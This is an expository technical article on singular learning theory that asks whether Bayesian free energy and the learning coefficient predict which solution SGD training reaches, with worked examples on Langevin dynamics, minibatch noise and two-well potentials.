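# Can Bayesian free energy predict which solution neural network training selects?

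## Posterior, marginal likelihood and free energy

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same predictions. Sumio Watanabe of the Tokyo Institute of Technology built much of the theory, starting in the late 1990s. Its central quantity is free energy, which one can in principle compute for any region of a network's parameter space. After a Bayesian learner has seen the training data, the region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability.

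Engineers rarely train large networks in the Bayesian way. They start from random parameters, run stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes many small steps that reduce the training error, and keep the one parameter setting where it stops. A large network has an enormous number of settings that fit its training data, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that these settings give very different answers on other inputs. So it matters which one training finds. If free energy predicted that, much about a trained network would follow from the geometry of its loss. Bayesian theory alone cannot settle whether it does, because SGD does not sample from the posterior.

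### Loss, prior and posterior

A network with parameters w, a list of d numbers, takes an input x and gives each possible output y a probability p(y|x, w). Its loss on n training examples is the average negative log-likelihood:

L(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ|xᵢ, w)

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, is exactly this quantity. Mean squared error also fits the definition, up to a constant and a scale factor, if one assumes Gaussian noise of fixed variance on the outputs. The scale factor depends on that variance, so halving the assumed variance doubles every difference in loss.

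Undoing the logarithm gives exp(−nL(w)), the probability of all n outputs under w, which statisticians call the likelihood. A Bayesian starts from a prior φ(w), a probability distribution that expresses which parameters are plausible before any data arrive, and multiplies it by the likelihood. Dividing by the total yields the posterior, the distribution over parameters after the data:

p(w|data) = exp(−nL(w)) φ(w) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw

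The total Z, called the marginal likelihood or evidence, is the probability the model assigns to the data when averaged over the prior rather than computed at a single w. By the chain rule of probability, it also equals the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each example given the earlier ones. The free energy is F = −log Z, so low free energy means high evidence. The name comes from statistical mechanics. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (Plummer, 2026) matches nL(w) to a system's energy and the posterior to the distribution over the system's states at a fixed temperature.

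### The free energy of a region and of a whole network

Let the integral run over one region U of parameter space only, and call the result Z(U). The local free energy of U is F(U) = −log Z(U), and the posterior probability of U is Z(U)/Z. For two regions U and V the total cancels:

P(U|data) / P(V|data) = Z(U) / Z(V) = exp(F(V) − F(U))

Free energy is measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. A difference of 1 nat corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a difference of 10 nats to odds of about 22,000 to 1.

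Height and width both count in the integral. Suppose a narrow region takes up a thousandth of the prior and its parameters make the data ten times as probable as those of a broad region, which takes up a twentieth. The broad region still wins by five to one, or 1.6 nats, although every parameter in it fits worse. (Conventions differ here. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, rescale the prior inside each region so that it integrates to one, and then have to add back minus the logarithm of the region's prior mass before they compare.)

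Statisticians have long used the free energy of a whole model, with the integral over all of parameter space, to choose between models rather than between solutions within one. An online tutorial, *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, fits polynomials to points from a noisy quadratic curve and approximates the free energy of each: 63.09 for a straight line, 62.80 for a quadratic, 64.83 for a cubic and 87.22 for a polynomial of degree 15. The quadratic has the lowest free energy, but by only 0.29 nats, which is odds of about four to three over the straight line.

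If non-overlapping regions cover the parameter space, Z is the sum of their Z(U). The largest term usually dominates the sum, so the free energy of the whole network is close to that of the region with the lowest free energy. A network can therefore have a high marginal likelihood because of a region that SGD never visits.

### Volume and the learning coefficient

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the predictions respond to each direction of change in w, is positive definite. In a regular model the loss around the best parameter is a quadratic bowl, and for large n

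F ≈ nL + (d/2) log n

with L taken at the best-fitting parameter. The second term comes from volume. The posterior shrinks to a ball whose radius is of order 1/√n, such a ball holds a share of the prior of order n^(−d/2), and minus the logarithm of that share is (d/2) log n. Each parameter therefore costs half of log n, about 4.6 nats at n = 10,000. The cost is the same at every minimum, so in a regular model it cannot help to tell one solution from another.

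Neural networks are singular, meaning not regular. For instance, if all the weights leading out of a hidden unit are zero, the weights leading into it can take any value without changing the output. A solution is degenerate if some parameters can change with little or no effect on the loss. The lowest-loss points around it then form a curve or a surface, possibly with crossings, and the Gaussian calculation no longer applies.

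What survives is the idea of measuring volume. Write K(w) for the amount by which the expected loss at w, averaged over all possible data, exceeds its minimum, and V(ε) for the prior volume of the parameters with K(w) at most ε. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. A smaller λ leaves a larger volume of parameters near the minimum. Levine compares two small cases. For K = w² on the line from −1 to 1, the good parameters form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. For K = a²b² on the square with sides from −1 to 1, the minimum is the cross formed by the two axes, and the good parameters lie close to it. Their area is 4√ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε), so λ is again 1/2, but m = 2. At ε = 0.0001, the good parameters fill 1% of the line and 5.6% of the square. For K = a² + b² on the same square, λ = 1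 and they fill only 0.008%.

From here the free energy is a short step away. The factor exp(−nK(w)) is close to one where K is below about 1/n and negligible where K is much larger, so the integral is roughly exp(−nL) times V(1/n). Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's formula:

F = nL + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + R

Here L is the training loss at a parameter w₀ with the lowest expected loss, and R is a random remainder that does not grow with n. In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the formula reduces to the earlier one, but in a singular model λ is at most d/2 and often much smaller. Levine notes that averaging predictions over the whole posterior gives an expected error on new data of about λ/n.

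Because λ depends on the shape of the valley, it can differ between solutions within the same network. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) define the local learning coefficient by measuring the volume only inside a small ball around one minimum. The coefficient is the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when an already small tolerance is halved. It stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, whereas flatness measures based only on second derivatives can change when the weights are simply rescaled.

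A small λ makes a solution simple only in this technical sense. Lau and colleagues give a one-parameter model that mixes two functions, f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x), where f₁ is a plain function such as the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. The lookup table has λ = 1/16 and the identity has λ = 1/2, because w⁸ is so flat near zero. Bayesian preference for low λ therefore does not by itself explain why networks learn functions that people find simple. The explanation must also include how the architecture maps parameters to functions.

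### The conditions on the formula

The formula is an approximation for large n. At n = 10,000, each extra unit of multiplicity changes the free energy by only 2.2 nats, but the formula gives no bound on the remainder at a given n, and Murfet and Troiani (2026) warn in *Programs as Singularities* that the lower-order terms may matter significantly in some problems. The proof also requires the log-likelihood to be an analytic function of the parameters, meaning that it equals its power series near every point. Networks with smooth activation functions usually meet this condition. The rectified linear unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs, has a kink at zero, and Chen and colleagues find that the log-likelihood is not analytic at some of the solutions in their toy model.

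Relatively finite variance is a harder condition to meet. For a single example, let f be the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under w₀ to its probability under w. The mean of f is K(w), and the condition requires the mean of f² to stay below a constant times K(w) near the minimum, so that sampling noise shrinks to zero along with the excess loss. This holds when some parameter reproduces the true distribution exactly, and also when the model is regular at the true distribution. Watanabe notes that it fails in general outside those cases, and Lau and colleagues think it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data.

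Without this condition, the formula can fail. Suppose two parameters in a region have the same expected loss but make different predictions. Summed over n examples, their log-likelihoods differ by about √n times the standard deviation of f. With a standard deviation of 1, that is 100 nats at n = 10,000, more than the 92 nats that a difference of ten in λ would contribute. If the two parameters lie in separate regions, the formula still holds because each region has its own nL term, so the condition is needed only within each region. A local version also requires that w₀ be at least as degenerate as any equally good parameter nearby.

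### Estimating λ by sampling

Mathematicians can calculate λ exactly with an algebraic procedure called resolution of singularities, but this is practical only for small models. For larger models, they estimate λ by sampling from a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power β, called the inverse temperature. The tempered posterior is proportional to exp(−βnL(w)) φ(w). It equals the ordinary posterior at β = 1 and is broader at smaller values of β.

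The volume argument gives −log Z(β) ≈ βnL(w₀) + λ log(βn) for the normalizing constant of the tempered posterior. Plummer's paper gives the standard identity that the derivative of −log Z(β) with respect to β is the average of nL(w) under that posterior. Differentiating the approximation shows that this average is about nL(w₀) + λ/β. At β = 1/log n, it becomes nL(w₀) + λ log n, which is the free energy to leading order. Watanabe named the average at this β the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, or WBIC. He proved that exactly one inverse temperature makes the average equal to the free energy, and that this inverse temperature approaches 1/log n as n grows. *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2015) stresses that finding the exact temperature for a given data set is hard, which is why practitioners use 1/log n instead.

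Lau and colleagues turned this into an estimator for a single trained network:

estimate of λ = (n / log n) × (average L(w) over the samples − L(w₀))

A Gaussian centred on the solution replaces the prior and keeps the samples nearby. The samples are drawn by SGLD, a minibatch form of gradient descent with added Gaussian noise. The estimate measures how much the loss rises when the parameters are perturbed in this way. With n = 10,000 and λ = 10, the average rise should be 0.0092.

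On deep linear networks, where the true coefficients are known, the estimates track them closely up to 100 million parameters. However, WBIC's random error as an estimate of the free energy grows like the square root of log n, according to *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019). *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) shows that WBIC's average lacks the log log n term, so it is too high when m exceeds 1. For the local version, it is conjectured but not proved that the localizing Gaussian leaves the coefficient unchanged, and nobody has worked out how narrow that Gaussian may be.

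### A worked crossover

Take two regions of one network. Region U is very degenerate, with λ = 10. Region V has λ = 40 and fits better, with a loss lower by 0.01. Leaving out the terms below log n,

F(V) − F(U) = 30 log n − 0.01 n

| Training examples n | Cost of V's higher λ (nats) | Gain from V's lower loss (nats) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 276 | 100 | U ahead by about 176 |
| 31,000 | 310 | 310 | tie |
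| 100,000 | 345 | 1,000 | V ahead by about 655 |

At 10,000 examples the posterior odds in favour of U exceed 10⁷⁶ to one, even though V contains the better solution. V's advantage from lower loss grows in proportion to n, while its complexity penalty grows only with log n, so the posterior must eventually favour V. Chen and colleagues, following Watanabe, call this internal model selection, because the posterior favours one region of a single model over another, much as a statistician selects one model over another. The switch from U to V is called a Bayesian phase transition.

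When the losses are equal, there is no crossover, and the odds in favour of U are n³⁰ to one, which increase with n. *Patterning* (2026) likewise treats λ as the quantity that determines which algorithm the posterior favours among several with the same loss.

The location of the tie is less certain than the table suggests. If the neglected terms favoured U by 50 nats, which could happen if V occupied a tiny part of the prior, the tie would move from 31,000 to about 36,500 examples.

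### Why the theorem is not about SGD

Each step of SGD computes the gradient of the loss on a random batch of examples and moves w a short distance against it, with the learning rate setting the length of the step. The result depends on the starting point, the learning rate, the batch size, any momentum from earlier steps, and when training stops. None of these appears in Watanabe's formula, which concerns an integral over all parameters.

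Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on the CIFAR10 image set and varied one training setting at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum each led to solutions with a lower estimated λ and better test accuracy, though the training loss reached zero in most runs. The association between low λ and good accuracy fits the Bayesian account, but the settings that changed λ have no counterpart in the posterior. The true values of λ for ResNet18 are also unknown, so the estimates are only useful for comparing runs.

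Duplicating the data can change which region the posterior favours without changing the path of gradient descent. With 20,000 examples, the posterior favours U over V by 97 nats in the example above. If we copy every example once and treat the copies as new data, n becomes 40,000 and the posterior favours V by 82 nats. But the average loss is the same function of w as before, so gradient descent on the full data set takes the same path from the same start. At least one of the two posteriors therefore favours a region where that path does not end.

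The coefficient λ describes the volume very close to a minimum. Gradient descent without noise reaches that minimum only if it starts in the minimum's basin of attraction, which can be small even when the volume near the minimum is large.

Lau and colleagues state that the role of λ in determining which solutions a network tends towards is rigorous only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect it holds for SGD too. Levine treats the connection between SGD and Bayesian learning as an open problem, but points to work by Khan and Rue, who derive SGD and many other optimizers as approximations of one Bayesian update rule. Their derivation suggests a connection, but approximating the update does not guarantee that SGD and Bayesian learning end in the same region of parameter space.

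### What "predict" can mean

The least demanding test of whether the posterior predicts the result of training compares functions rather than parameters, since many parameter settings compute the same function. Let P_SGD(f|S) be the probability, over random starts and batches, that training with SGD on a data set S ends with the function f, and let P_B(f|S) be the probability that a sample from the posterior computes f. The two probabilities can agree even if SGD ends in quite different parts of parameter space from those where the posterior is concentrated.

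Murfet and Troiani study Bayesian inference over Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. Two machines that solve the same problem have equal loss on every data set but can differ in λ, so the posterior can distinguish them even when their outputs are identical. Free energy cannot always predict which region training reaches, however, because of symmetry. Swapping two hidden units of a network produces a second region with the same free energy, provided the prior treats the units alike, and the starting point then determines which of the two regions training reaches. A fair test must count such regions as one or measure how often training reaches each of them over many runs.

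A third possibility is to predict the order of learning stages. Training loss often stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. Chen and colleagues propose that a phase transition of the posterior underlies such a drop, which they call the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. The posterior moves from simple, inaccurate regions to complex, accurate ones as the number of examples grows. Under this hypothesis, SGD makes the same moves as the number of steps grows. No formula converts steps into examples, so the hypothesis covers which transitions occur and in what order, but not when.

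Finally, one can compute the free energy of several whole networks and check whether it ranks them in the same order as their test errors after ordinary training. This doesn't require knowing any individual solution. Success in this sense of prediction is the weakest evidence about how SGD selects a solution, because free energy and test error can rank networks alike even when the region of parameter space that determines the evidence is far from the region that training reaches.

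## Noisy gradient descent in simple wells

Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with Gaussian noise of fixed variance added at every step. Physicists use it to describe a particle moving downhill through a liquid while molecules jostle it. Langevin dynamics moves through parameter space much as SGD does, but in the long run it spends time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. In wells with one or two parameters, we can work out which properties SGD would need to match this long-run behavior, and what happens when it lacks them.

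### Why Langevin dynamics samples the posterior

Write E(w) = L(w) − (1/n) log φ(w) for the average loss with the prior's share added, so that the posterior is proportional to exp(−nE(w)). One step of Langevin dynamics is

w ← w − η∇E(w) + √(2ηT) ξ

Here η is a small step size, ξ is a fresh vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and T, the temperature, sets the amount of noise. Imagine a huge number of copies of the network following this rule, each with its own noise, and let ρ(w) be the density of copies at w. For very small steps the density obeys the Fokker–Planck equation, which keeps account of the copies that enter and leave each place:

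∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ∇E + T∇ρ)

The term ρ∇E comes from copies moving downhill, and T∇ρ comes from noise spreading them out of regions where they are concentrated. If ρ = exp(−E/T)/Z, then ∇ρ = −ρ∇E/T, so the two terms cancel at every point and the density does not change over time. At T = 1/n this density is the posterior. As long as the loss grows fast enough to keep copies from escaping to infinity, this is the only stationary density, and the copies approach it from any starting distribution.

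SGD's steps are noisy too, because a random batch gives a slightly wrong gradient. Let C be the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples. A batch of B examples then has gradient noise with covariance C/B. SGD inherits the Langevin result if it meets four conditions (and if weight decay or a similar term supplies the prior's share of the gradient):

- The noise is Gaussian, equally strong in every direction and the same at every place, so that C = cI for some constant c.
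- The temperature is right. Equating the noise variance of one SGD step, η²c/B, with the Langevin variance 2ηT gives T = ηc/2B, and this must equal 1/n.
- The steps are small.
- The run lasts long enough to forget its starting point.

The temperature is easy to get wrong. With a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 100 and c = 1, SGD runs at T = 0.0005. The posterior's temperature for 50,000 examples is 0.00002, so SGD is 25 times too hot. A learning rate of 0.004 would make the two temperatures equal. SGD's temperature does not depend on the number of examples n, so duplicating the data lowers the posterior's temperature but leaves SGD's unchanged.

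Large steps make the iterates spread too widely. In a parabolic well with curvature h (the second derivative of the loss), the rule above gives w a long-run variance of T/(h(1 − ηh/2)) instead of T/h. The variance is 5% too large at ηh = 0.1 and 100% too large at ηh = 1, and the iterates diverge at ηh = 2. SGLD, the minibatch version of Langevin dynamics, has a further error because its batch noise adds to the noise it injects deliberately. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) show in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* that SGLD with a fixed step size therefore overstates the spread of the posterior. Too wide a spread also raises the average loss of the samples, which would increase the SGLD estimates of λ described earlier.

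### Two wells of equal depth

This example has a single parameter w, which lies between −2 and 2 and has a flat prior. The loss falls to zero at two minima, one at w = −1 with curvature 1 and the other at w = +1 with curvature 100. A ridge of height 0.5 at w = 0 separates them, and there are walls at both ends of the interval. In the broad well, the loss follows a parabola up to the ridge. In the narrow well, it rises to almost 0.5 within a distance of 0.1 from the minimum and then slopes up gently, so that both basins of attraction are 2 units wide.

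Noiseless gradient descent from a uniformly random start ends in each well half of the time, because the position of the ridge alone determines which starting points lead to which well. Langevin dynamics has a stationary distribution proportional to exp(−L/T), which near a minimum with curvature h is a Gaussian bell of area √(2πT/h). At T = 0.01 the area is 0.25 for the broad well and 0.025 for the narrow one, so the broad well has 10 times the probability mass.

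Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, call such an area the evidence for a minimum. The local free energy of a basin is minus the logarithm of this area, up to a constant, and here the two basins' free energies differ by log 10, or 2.3 nats. Both minima are regular and have λ = 1/2, so the difference is in the remainder of Watanabe's formula and does not grow with n. It does grow with the number of parameters. If the two minima had curvatures of 1 and 100 in each of ten directions, the odds would be 10¹⁰ to 1.

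A walker that starts in the narrow well can correct the even split only by crossing the ridge. The time this takes typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier, a result that Mandt and colleagues take from the physicist Hendrik Kramers:

escape time ∝ exp(ΔL / T)

With a barrier of 0.5 and a temperature of 0.01, the exponential factor in the escape time is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. No training run lasts that long. The factor that multiplies the exponential depends on the shapes of the wells, but one can find its ratio for the two wells without Kramers's full formula. Once the distribution is stationary, equal numbers of walkers must cross the ridge in each direction. The broad well holds ten times as many walkers, so each must leave at a tenth of the rate of a walker in the narrow well. The preference for the broad well therefore comes from its lower escape rate and appears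 only once walkers start to escape.

Raising the temperature shrinks this factor quickly. At T = 0.05 it is e¹⁰, about 22,000, which a long run could manage. But the posterior fixes the temperature at 1/n, where n is the number of examples, so T = 0.01 corresponds to only 100 examples. With 10,000 examples and the same barrier in average loss, the factor is e⁵⁰⁰⁰. More data therefore makes it harder to reach the posterior by crossing barriers, unless the solutions form connected curves or surfaces that noisy gradient descent can follow without climbing.

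The walker settles within a single well in a time of about 1/h. Its loss and spread then look stationary, even though the starting points still determine what fraction of walkers is in each well.

### Minibatch noise in a quadratic well

Mandt and colleagues asked what SGD with a constant learning rate does once it has settled into one well. They assume Gaussian noise with a constant covariance, steps small enough for a continuous-time description, and a quadratic loss with positive curvature in every direction. If H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives at the minimum, the stationary distribution is a Gaussian whose covariance Σ satisfies

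HΣ + ΣH = (η/B) C

The posterior in the same well is a Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹/n. If Σ is any multiple of H⁻¹, the left side is a multiple of the identity, so plain SGD reproduces the posterior's shape only if its noise is equally strong in all directions.

Real batch noise tends to be larger in directions of higher curvature instead. When the model contains the true distribution, the covariance of the single-example gradients at the true parameter equals the Fisher information, and so does the Hessian of the expected loss. Setting C = H in the equation gives Σ = (η/2B) I, the same spread in every direction. At the same distance from the minimum, the gradient is a hundred times larger along a direction with curvature 100 than along one with curvature 1, but the noise variance is also a hundred times larger, so the two effects cancel.

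For a well with curvatures 1 and 100, the posterior variances are 1/n and 0.01/n, a ratio of 100 to 1. No choice of learning rate can repair SGD's ratio of 1 to 1. Mandt and colleagues derive the learning rate that brings SGD closest to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of the two densities. With d parameters it is η = 2Bd/(n tr C), where tr C is the sum of the noise variances. In this well that comes to 4B/(101n), with the following result:

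| Curvature | n × posterior variance | n × SGD variance, best learning rate | n × SGD variance, preconditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

SGD's spread is fifty times too small in the flat direction and two times too large in the steep one. As the last column shows, multiplying each gradient by the preconditioning matrix (2B/n) C⁻¹ makes SGD sample the exact posterior under the same assumptions. But the full matrix has d² entries, too many for large networks, and a diagonal version gives only an approximation. Momentum doesn't fix the mismatch because it rescales the covariance without changing its shape.

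The mismatch is easy to miss. An online tutorial, *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior*, derives the equal spread and then treats the result as a tempered posterior, which is correct only if all the curvatures are equal. In its experiment, which fits the mean and spread of a normal distribution to 200 points, SGD appears to match the posterior very well. But the model's curvatures are about 1 and 2 in the coordinates the code uses, so the mismatch is small.

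The tutorial's other model is a mixture of two normal distributions, with one parameter for the mixing weight and one for the position of the second component. This model is singular, and the quadratic approximation fails more clearly here. It predicts that SGD's distribution is centred on the best fit, which had a weight of 0.49 and a position of 0.14. SGD instead averaged 0.31 and 0.20, much closer to the posterior mean of 0.34 and 0.24. The tutorial also reports predicted variances about ten times too large, but its formula omits the learning rate, and including the run's value of 0.1 removes most of the gap. This is one run on one small data set, so the closeness to the posterior mean may be luck.

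Noise that follows the curvature also changes how SGD divides its time between two wells. In the earlier example, the wells have curvatures 1 and 100. If the noise variance in each is proportional to its curvature and the broad well is at temperature 0.01, the narrow one is at temperature 1. Assuming the noise keeps its strength all the way up to the ridge, the exponential factor in the escape time is e^0.5, or 1.6, for the narrow well and still e⁵⁰ for the broad one. SGD therefore soon leaves the narrow well and stays in the broad one, whereas the posterior would keep 1/11 of its mass in the narrow well. Both favour the broad well, but SGD does so far more strongly, because of the difference in noise between the wells and not the area under the bell.

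### The noise scale and the evidence argument

Smith and Le wanted to explain why networks trained with small batches often do better on new data than networks trained with large ones. Starting from the summed loss rather than the average, they describe SGD by a stochastic differential equation and find that the learning rate, batch size and number of examples affect the noise only through one number:

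g = η(n/B − 1) ≈ ηn/B

This is the noise scale. In these units the posterior has temperature 1, and SGD's temperature would be gc/2 if the noise were equally strong everywhere. With momentum coefficient m, the noise scale becomes ηn/(B(1 − m)). Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all raise it, and the same three changes lowered the estimated λ in Lau and colleagues' ResNet18 runs.

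The evidence argument builds on the areas of the wells. For a minimum with many parameters, Smith and Le approximate minus the log evidence by

(summed loss at the minimum) + ½ Σ log(hᵢ/α)

where the loss includes the prior's penalty, the hᵢ are its curvatures, and α is the curvature of the penalty, which a Gaussian prior supplies. A minimum can earn a high evidence by being deep or by being broad. Langevin dynamics at the posterior's temperature lands in each minimum in proportion to this evidence. Batch noise is not equally strong in all directions, but earlier experiments by Keskar and colleagues had found that it too drives SGD away from sharp minima. Smith and Le therefore propose that SGD makes a similar trade, in which the gradient pulls towards depth and the noise pushes towards breadth. Too little noise would leave the network in sharp minima and too much would keep it from fitting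 the data, so some intermediate batch size should be best, and it should grow in proportion to ηn.

They tested this on a network with 800 hidden units that classifies handwritten MNIST digits. Most runs used only 1,000 training images. Test accuracy did peak at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude. It also grew in proportion to the number of training images once there were more than about 20,000, and it shifted with momentum as the formula predicts.

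These results support the noise scale better than the Bayesian evidence. Any theory in which the noise acts only through g predicts the same proportions, and the results don't show that the best noise scale corresponds to the posterior's own temperature rather than a colder or hotter one. The network's Hessian was too large for Smith and Le to compute the evidence of any of its minima. They did compute the evidence for a logistic regression on 800 images of zeros and ones, where it tracked the test loss closely as they varied the strength of the prior. But that model has only one minimum, so it can't test which minimum SGD selects. When they added weight decay to the digit network, the advantage of small batches shrank considerably, which suggests that some of the benefit of noise was ordinary regularization.

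### When SGD minimizes a different potential

In the quadratic well with C = H, SGD's stationary density is a round Gaussian. It is the density that Langevin dynamics would produce on the loss ½|w|², in which every curvature is 1, and not on the loss that SGD was given. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, turn this observation into a general definition. If ρ is SGD's stationary density, they call

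Φ(w) = −(η/2B) log ρ(w)

the implicit potential. They prove that the distribution of SGD's iterates moves steadily towards the minimum of the average of Φ minus η/2B times the entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. This has the form of variational inference, which approximates a posterior by minimizing a free energy over distributions, here with a uniform prior. But Φ equals the training loss only if the noise is equally strong in all directions. The theorem alone predicts little, since one needs the stationary density to define Φ in the first place. Its value lies in separating what SGD minimizes from what the programmer wrote down.

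For small networks trained on MNIST and the CIFAR image sets, Chaudhari and Soatto found that only 0.3% to 2% of the eigenvalues of C were distinguishable from zero, so batches add almost no noise along most directions. A posterior spreads most widely where the loss is flat, but nothing drives SGD to spread along a flat direction that receives no noise.

Unequal noise can also keep the parameters circulating after their probability density has stopped changing. In Langevin dynamics, the downhill flow and the spreading caused by noise cancel at every point. In SGD they may not, and the density stays constant because as much probability flows into each region as out of it. Chaudhari and Soatto illustrate this with a two-well potential, to which they add a rotating force that leaves the stationary density unchanged. When the rotating force is weak, the points where the total force vanishes move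 slightly away from the bottoms of the wells, and when it is strong, trajectories settle into loops around the saddle point between the wells. However, they choose the rotating force by hand, and the combined force is not the gradient of any loss, so the example doesn't show that batch noise causes circulation.

They also overstate their case by presenting circulation as a general consequence of unequal noise. In a quadratic well, circulation appears when the principal axes of the noise do not line up with those of the curvature. In the well with C = H, the flow and the spreading cancel at every point, so there is no circulation and only the potential differs from the loss.

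To look for loops in a real network, they trained a small one on shrunken MNIST images for 100,000 passes through the data. The weights stayed correlated over very long times, and their movements had slow periodic components. Slow drift along nearly flat directions would also produce long correlations, so the evidence for closed loops is suggestive at best. The evidence that the noise is unequal is much stronger, and unequal noise is enough to keep training from sampling the posterior.

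### Thermodynamic free energy

Even if Φ is unknown, we can test whether SGD behaves as though it minimized some free energy. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) did this in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, using the thermodynamic formula F = U − TS, where U is the average training loss over SGD's stationary distribution and S is the entropy of that distribution. They hypothesize that SGD with a fixed learning rate minimizes F at a temperature T that rises with the learning rate.

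They trained convolutional networks and versions of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in a narrow version that cannot fit all the training images and a wide one that can. Normalization layers make the network's output independent of the size of the weights, but the size still affects how much a given step changes their direction. To keep the effective learning rate constant, they held the weights on a sphere of radius 1. They trained the simpler network for 1.6 million steps at each of 28 learning rates. They estimated the entropy from the distances between neighbouring points among 1,000 successive iterates.

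Sadrtdinov and colleagues fit the temperature as the slope dU/dS, the change in loss per unit of entropy from one learning rate to the next. At that temperature, F has its minimum at the observed learning rate by construction. The experiment instead tests whether there is a single well-behaved slope at each learning rate, and whether the slope rises with the learning rate. In the narrow networks it rose steadily, for the CIFAR-10 convolutional network over learning rates from 0.00018 to 0.01. The wide version of that network behaved the same way between 0.001 and about 0.005.

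At lower learning rates the wide networks never became stationary. Their loss and entropy kept falling together, and the fitted temperature decayed towards zero. Sadrtdinov and colleagues attribute this to the noise. If a network can fit every example perfectly, the gradient of each example vanishes at the solution. Every batch gradient then vanishes too, and SGD stops instead of wandering. Chaudhari and Soatto had found the noise nearly constant over training, but in the wide networks it shrank along with the gradient. This matters for selection because the solutions a Bayesian would compare by free energy often have zero training loss, and there SGD loses the noise it would need to move between them.

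The thermodynamic and the Bayesian free energy are close relatives. The Bayesian F = −log Z is also the smallest value, over all distributions q of the parameters, of

n × (average loss under q) − (entropy of q) − (average of log φ under q)

Dividing the Bayesian free energy by n gives U − TS with T = 1/n, plus a term for the prior. That term is constant for a uniform prior on a sphere, so the two free energies in this experiment differ mainly in temperature. The Bayesian temperature does not depend on the learning rate, while Sadrtdinov and colleagues infer theirs from SGD's behaviour.

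The comparison is also narrower than the Bayesian one because it ranks the stationary distributions of different learning rates against each other, not against all possible distributions. The entropy comes from a short stretch of a single run, so it measures only the spread of SGD within the region where that run settled. In the example with two wells, it would reflect the width of only the well that the walker occupies. Sadrtdinov and colleagues add that their entropy estimate may be biased in such a high-dimensional space, and that they tested only plain SGD with one batch size.

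Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, a theoretical paper from September 2026, apply free energy to functions instead of parameters. For squared loss, the error e of a network (its output minus the target) shrinks under gradient flow as de/dt = −Me, where the learning operator M determines how fast each component of the error disappears. M itself changes during training. With noise of strength σ², the free energy of an error e is

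½⟨e, M⁻¹e⟩ − σ² log Ω(e)

The energy term comes from the training dynamics, not from a likelihood. Ω is the multiplicity, roughly the volume of parameter settings that implement the function, weighted by how often training visits them. A Bayesian would instead weight that volume by the prior, which we can write down before training starts.

Integrating over small fluctuations of the error adds a term (σ²/2) log det(M⁻¹ + Q), where Q measures how quickly the multiplicity falls as the function moves in each direction. This term resembles the curvature penalty in Smith and Le's evidence. For given eigenvalues, it is smallest when the large eigenvalues of M are paired with the small eigenvalues of Q. For example, if M has eigenvalues 10 and 1 and Q has eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, pairing 10 with 0.1 gives a free energy 0.55σ² lower than pairing 10 with 1. Noise therefore favours networks that learn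 fastest in the directions that many parameter settings can realize. Zhang and colleagues show, under further statistical assumptions, that these are the smooth directions for ReLU networks.

The preference vanishes as σ² goes to zero, so gradient descent without noise should lack it. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing this by comparing noisy and noiseless training at equal error. Their derivation assumes equally strong noise in all directions of function space, which random errors added to the labels can produce but ordinary batches do not. It also describes only the surroundings of one network state at a time. Comparing two separate solutions would require the full free energy of each and the barrier between them, which they leave to future work.

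## Crossing valleys of equal loss

In the previous section, a walker had to climb a ridge to move from one well to another. Noise can move it along a connected valley of lowest-loss points without any climb. Where two valleys cross, the loss has no curvature and the quadratic approximation fails. The valleys have equal loss but can differ in λ, so crossings are a good place to test whether noisy training moves towards lower free energy.

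### Larsson's example

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, considers the loss V = x₁^(2k₁) x₂^(2k₂). With k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1 it becomes

V = x₁⁴ x₂²

which is zero on both axes. Around the horizontal axis (x₂ = 0) the loss rises as the square of the distance, so λ = 1/2. Around the vertical axis (x₁ = 0) it rises as the fourth power, so λ = 1/4. The horizontal valley is therefore the narrow one and the vertical valley the wide one.

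Larsson writes Langevin dynamics as dX = −β∇V dt + √2 dB, where B is Brownian motion, the continuous-time form of Gaussian noise. With β = n, the dynamics sample the posterior for n examples, and one unit of time corresponds to n/η steps of size η.

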